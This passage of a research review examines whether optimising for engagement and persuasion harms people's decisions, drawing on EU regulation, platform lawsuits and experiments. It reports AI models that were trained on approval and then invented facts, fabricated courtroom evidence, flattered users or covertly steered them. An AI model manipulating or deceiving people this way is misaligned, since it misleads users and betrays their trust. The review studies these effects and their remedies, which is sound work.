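| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Deceptive interfaces used by any online trader | Honest-looking designs that hold attention |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Features that encourage compulsive use | Features stay on unless users switch them off |

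The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban covers distortion that is the system's objective or only its effect, so it can apply even if optimisation produced the technique without the company intending it. But the ban also requires significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that steers a million people towards slightly worse books.

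The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree to it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover and add newly discovered tricks to a list of banned designs without waiting for a new law. The second power responds to the worry that rules lag behind. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such adverts doesn't include it.

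The proposal also treats engagement as something that can harm consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A design could therefore be unfair because it keeps someone scrolling, even if she buys nothing. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

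The proposal mainly requires an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered switching them off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears another round of tedious choices like those on cookie banners.

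An off switch would probably help some people. In Timko and Adena's experiment, people who could adjust the news app used it less than those who couldn't. But an off switch doesn't change what the platform optimises for, and it does little for someone who stays on an app only because her friends do.

### The cases against platforms

The Digital Services Act lets regulators challenge a platform's design. In February 2026, two years after opening its investigation, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender.

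Changing the recommender may matter most. In the Chinese experiment by Luo and colleagues, reminders to go to bed increased late-night use while the algorithm was still selecting for engagement. In November the European Commission made a second preliminary finding, this one about the recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how users who interact with videos about sadness or body image are shown more of them.

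TikTok disputes both findings. It called the first "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the case but argues that enforcement is slow because regulators must prove a breach without clear standards. She would make companies prove their designs are safe.

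In the United States, lawsuits have won money and some design changes. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion, while *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access to its apps and the time they spend on them each day.

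Limits that apply to all teenagers at once could make it easier for each of them to leave an app they stay on because the others do. But teenagers could also move to rival apps without such limits, in which case total screen time might hardly fall.

A separate Los Angeles case brought by two teenagers ended without a verdict. TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap had all settled by early November, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies agreed to change anything. The settlements show that the companies would rather pay than risk a verdict, but not that their designs caused harm.

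### Measured and assumed adaptation

The best evidence of adaptation is about individuals. Randomised trials show that training can help people recognise manipulation and refuse some requests, usually for days or weeks. Evidence that rivals correct each other comes mostly from economic theory and from experiments in which people always hear both sides. The benefits of the new rules and settlements are still forecasts. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but nobody can yet measure the Act's effect on their decisions.

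Even the trials with individuals don't test whether people can keep up, because the persuader stays the same. A real optimiser would continue testing after people had learned to spot its tricks, and keep whatever still worked on them. To measure that, researchers would have to train people, optimise the persuader again on those same people, and see how much of their resistance remained after several rounds.

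## Do these cases share one mechanism?

Studies of politics, advertising, feeds and chatbots have used such different methods that similar results could have different causes. The most direct test of a shared cause is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which applied one training procedure to sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

### One training procedure, three settings

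El and Zou trained two small open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, separately for each setting. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages about it. Its instructions told it to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both messages and chose the one that would win their purchase, vote or like.
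3. The researchers kept the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model further on the winning messages. In one version of the procedure, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models then received 1,024 new items in each setting. Those also trained on comments beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. GPT-4o checked their messages for five kinds of harm.

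| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Relative change | Llama, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
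| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the increases were tiny. The 39.6% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 4 extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and its counts for Qwen's pitches overlapped, ranging from 7 to 11 before training and from 10 to 15 after. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49.

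"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. In one post, a trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But the measure would also count a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it misses false claims without numbers. It is also debatable whether populist language is a harm, since the category includes phrases such as "fight for the people".

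In two cases, harm and success did not rise together, which suggests that exploitation was not the main source of the models' success. Llama's social media posts became more popular, winning 52.4% of contests, while containing fewer unsupported numbers. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but were barely more successful, winning 50.5% of contests.

The experiment's main weakness as a test of a shared mechanism is its simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini made the choices in all three settings, so any common pattern may reflect what that model tends to choose rather than a weakness that people share. Some of the characters it played were also odd stand-ins for voters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

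El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more contests, but harm increased less consistently. Across both versions of the training, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second. Misrepresentation and populist language increased with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

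El and Zou used human participants to check only the gain in persuasiveness, and only for sales. In 520 of 925 choices (56%), the participants said the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy the product. El and Zou didn't test whether the descriptions left these people with false beliefs about the product.

### Longer training in a simulated courtroom

El and Zou compared each model before and after a single round of training, so their results give little evidence of whether harm keeps growing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) followed models through 100 steps of training. Two small Qwen models acted as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a larger one played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify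 invented claims. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how far the juror moved towards conviction.

With a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% belief in guilt, the prosecutors went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in nearly all cases with the stubborn juror and in 73% with a neutral juror, who started at 50%. Scepticism may therefore push an optimiser towards fabrication if the sceptic can't check the claims. The juror had no guarantee that the prosecutor would report the evidence honestly, unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

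The models also made more things up when they tried to sell house viewings or gave nutrition advice, which they had never trained to do. This is some of the best evidence for a shared cause on the optimiser's side, because behaviour that training rewarded in one setting carried over to others.

Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 simulated trials to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, much as measuring only the total persuasive force of a campaign doesn't separate sound reasons from exploitation.

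An AI model played the juror, and the same model judged which tactics the prosecutors had used, so any blind spots it had could have affected both results. Real people may also respond differently from an AI juror. In the large British study of political chatbots, telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive.

### Four candidate mechanisms

Research on the four cases suggests four ways in which optimisation could lead people to decide badly. Each suggests a different remedy:

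- **Selection on a proxy.** The optimiser keeps whatever raises the measured response, including anything that works by exploiting a weakness. The remedy is to change what it measures.
- **More claims than people can check.** Slowing the sender down or helping the listener to check should reduce the harm.
- **Impulse overriding reflection.** Pauses and limits should help.
- **Trust in an adviser with a hidden interest.** People rely on advice without knowing that the adviser gains from a particular choice. They need to know about the interest, or someone needs to remove it.

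Selection on a proxy describes what the optimiser does, while the other three describe what happens to the person, so they can work together. A feed that selects for viewing time may end up promoting videos that override reflection, and a campaign that selects for persuasion may end up using a flood of claims because that works best. The cases could therefore all involve selection on a proxy even if they affect people through different mechanisms.

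In the table, "measured" means a study with real people or real posts observed the mechanism fairly directly. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect or comes from simulations, and "absent" means the studies discussed so far give no clear evidence of it.

| Mechanism | Political persuasion | Advertising | Feeds | Chatbots giving personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on a proxy | Measured: choosing the most persuasive replies slightly reduced accuracy | Inferred: simulated sales training increased misrepresentation | Measured: Twitter's ranking chose political posts that users wanted less | Inferred: training on simulated users' approval produced harmful advice |
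| More claims than people can check | Inferred: the AI lost its lead over debaters at human length and speed | Absent: chatbots selling books rarely invented facts | Absent: much of what holds attention makes no claim | Inferred: GPT-4 met challenges to its business advice with more statistics |
| Impulse overriding reflection | Absent | Absent: experiments didn't isolate unplanned purchases | Measured: people paid to limit their own use | Inferred: people chose flattering advisers because talking to them was easy |
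| Trust in an adviser with a hidden interest | Measured: a covertly slanted assistant changed views on social media | Measured: advisers secretly promoting a worse fund misled people | Absent | Measured: assistants with hidden goals led people to harmful options |

No mechanism has been measured in all four cases. Hidden interest comes closest, with experiments in three. But the assistants in those experiments had instructions about what to promote, so hidden interest can work without optimisation. There is good evidence of self-control problems only for feeds and apps, and even there the main experiment didn't vary the apps' design.

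An "absent" entry may only mean that nobody has looked. For example, people might make political donations on impulse, and a feed's owner might favour posts that serve its own interests without telling users.

### Different tactics for different responses

If the cases share one human weakness, tactics that exploit it should work similarly in all of them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may not hold even within politics. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

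Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's attitudes, but it was the worst of eight approaches for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that combined all the tactics. Across 15 set-ups in the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned was closely correlated with attitude change (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15).

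The two effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Making many claims may therefore help change minds, but getting supporters to act seems to depend on something else.

The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. All eight approaches increased signing by similar amounts, so any link with attitude change would be hard to detect. Also, in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with an AI told to explain what the charity's work achieves than with professional canvassers, but the experiment didn't compare giving information with other approaches.

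The effects of manipulative tactics also vary by topic. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the instruction that had made no significant difference on public policy led more people to switch their preference between health supplements. In the investment task, it strengthened people's existing leanings but didn't make more of them switch.

One weakness could be stronger in some subjects than in others, so these differences don't rule out a shared mechanism. A better test would study the same people in all four cases. If one weakness explained all four, people who were easily misled by a political chatbot should also tend to overuse feeds and accept bad financial advice.

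### The test of a shared remedy

If these cases share a cause, they should also respond to the same remedy. Disclosure is the easiest remedy to compare, and its effects vary widely. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled 32 estimates and found that warnings reduced chatbots' persuasive effects by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The reduction was similar across topics.

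The content of the warning seems to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that they were talking to an AI had almost no effect. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, although nearly everyone remembered seeing it. The label didn't tell people which way the chatbot leaned. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence.

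Disclosure has worked less well against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed warnings changed what people thought of a flattering adviser but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One suggested reason is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and a warning doesn't change that feeling. A warning and "Sponsored" labels also made no significant difference in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

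None of these studies tested disclosure on feeds, but it probably wouldn't do much for self-control. Most people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on their apps without being paid to, so they already knew they had a problem. Telling them that an app encourages overuse would add little. Conversely, a daily time limit wouldn't help someone who picks the wrong fund after a short conversation with a biased adviser.

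This is fairly strong evidence against a single mechanism on the human side. It would be stronger if the warnings had been the same, since the political warnings may have worked better than the shopping labels because they were better written rather than because political persuasion works differently.

Changing the objective is a more promising shared remedy, because it acts on the optimiser. Wei and colleagues deducted points from their simulated prosecutors for each of 11 manipulative tactics, which cut the use of these tactics by more than half but also made the prosecutors less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by about 27% during training, compared with roughly 75% when the reward ignored tactics. Starting the training with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model led to less manipulation and more persuasion.

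By contrast, models trained to recognise fabricated claims did so almost perfectly but used manipulative tactics nearly as much as before. While the reward still favoured persuasion alone, a model could detect that a claim was false and still use it.

Experiments with people fit this pattern. Chatbots told to argue for the right answer, or to promote the better fund, improved people's choices. But changing the objective means something different in each case. The courtroom penalty required a list of manipulative tactics, and it reduced pressure on the juror more than distortion of the facts. Such a list would be of little use for a feed whose videos are honest but hard to stop watching. The feed's owner would need to measure whether people were glad they had kept watching.

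### One gap or several

One reply is that all four mechanisms exploit the same gap between the response an optimiser measures and the interests of the person responding. John and colleagues make the most ambitious case for a common structure, including social media, markets and elections in a long list of proxy failures. Another example on their list is colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902 to fight the plague, and some residents began breeding rats.

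In each case that John and colleagues describe, a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" using a proxy for that goal. A social media company might want to entertain people but select videos by clicks and viewing time. John and colleagues accept that the physical mechanisms differ, but argue that the underlying structure is the same. After other researchers commented on the article, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024) concluded that their responses confirmed a single core phenomenon.

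Some commentators disagreed. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argued that proxies shouldn't count as successes or failures, because most abstract goals can't be translated into one concrete measure. Deciding well is such a goal. For example, someone can have accurate beliefs and still regret her choice.

A more serious problem is that the regulator may not share the person's goal. OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to flatter people, so its use of thumbs-up ratings fits John and colleagues' account well. But a seller that tells a chatbot to promote sponsored books gets what it wanted. The proxy has worked for the seller, and any harm comes from a conflict of interest. Better measurement would help a company that shares its users' goals, but would only make other companies more effective at pursuing their own.

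Even proxy failures among well-meaning companies have different causes. Besides imperfect correlations and perverse incentives, *Building less-flawed metrics* lists a lack of suitable data and confusion about the goal. The remedies differ too. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests using one proxy to optimise and a second, with unrelated errors, to estimate the true value of the result. A platform could choose videos by viewing time and then survey viewers to find out how good the chosen videos were. This would reveal that viewing time had overstated the value of some videos, but it wouldn't help the platform find better ones if longer viewing doesn't benefit viewers.

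The idea of a gap also risks being circular, because a gap can't explain harm if the harm is the only evidence for it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes the idea more useful by setting out when maximising a proxy must eventually do damage. In the paper's model, resources are limited, so improving what the proxy measures eventually means cutting what it leaves out. If completely losing something the proxy leaves out would make people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in return, then maximising the proxy will eventually make them worse off.

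For example, a feed has 100 places for posts, and E of them go to entertaining posts and I to informative ones. The company measures only entertainment, but the feed's value to the user is

value = √E + √I

The square roots mean that each extra post of one kind adds less than the last. A feed with 20 entertaining posts and 80 informative ones is worth 13.4. As the company replaces informative posts with entertaining ones, the value rises to 14.1 at 50 of each, then falls to 10 when no informative posts are left. If informative posts mattered much less, so that value = √E + 0.3√I, replacing all 80 of them would raise the value from 7.2 to 10. Neth's condition holds in the first case but not in the second.

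Used this way, the gap helps explain the cases, because researchers can ask what a measure leaves out, and how much people would lose without it, before any harm appears. But Neth's result covers only the long run. It doesn't predict how soon optimising a feed will start to make it worse, or whether the company will stop before then. It also doesn't show how the influence works on people, which someone needs to know to choose between a warning, a time limit and a second opinion.
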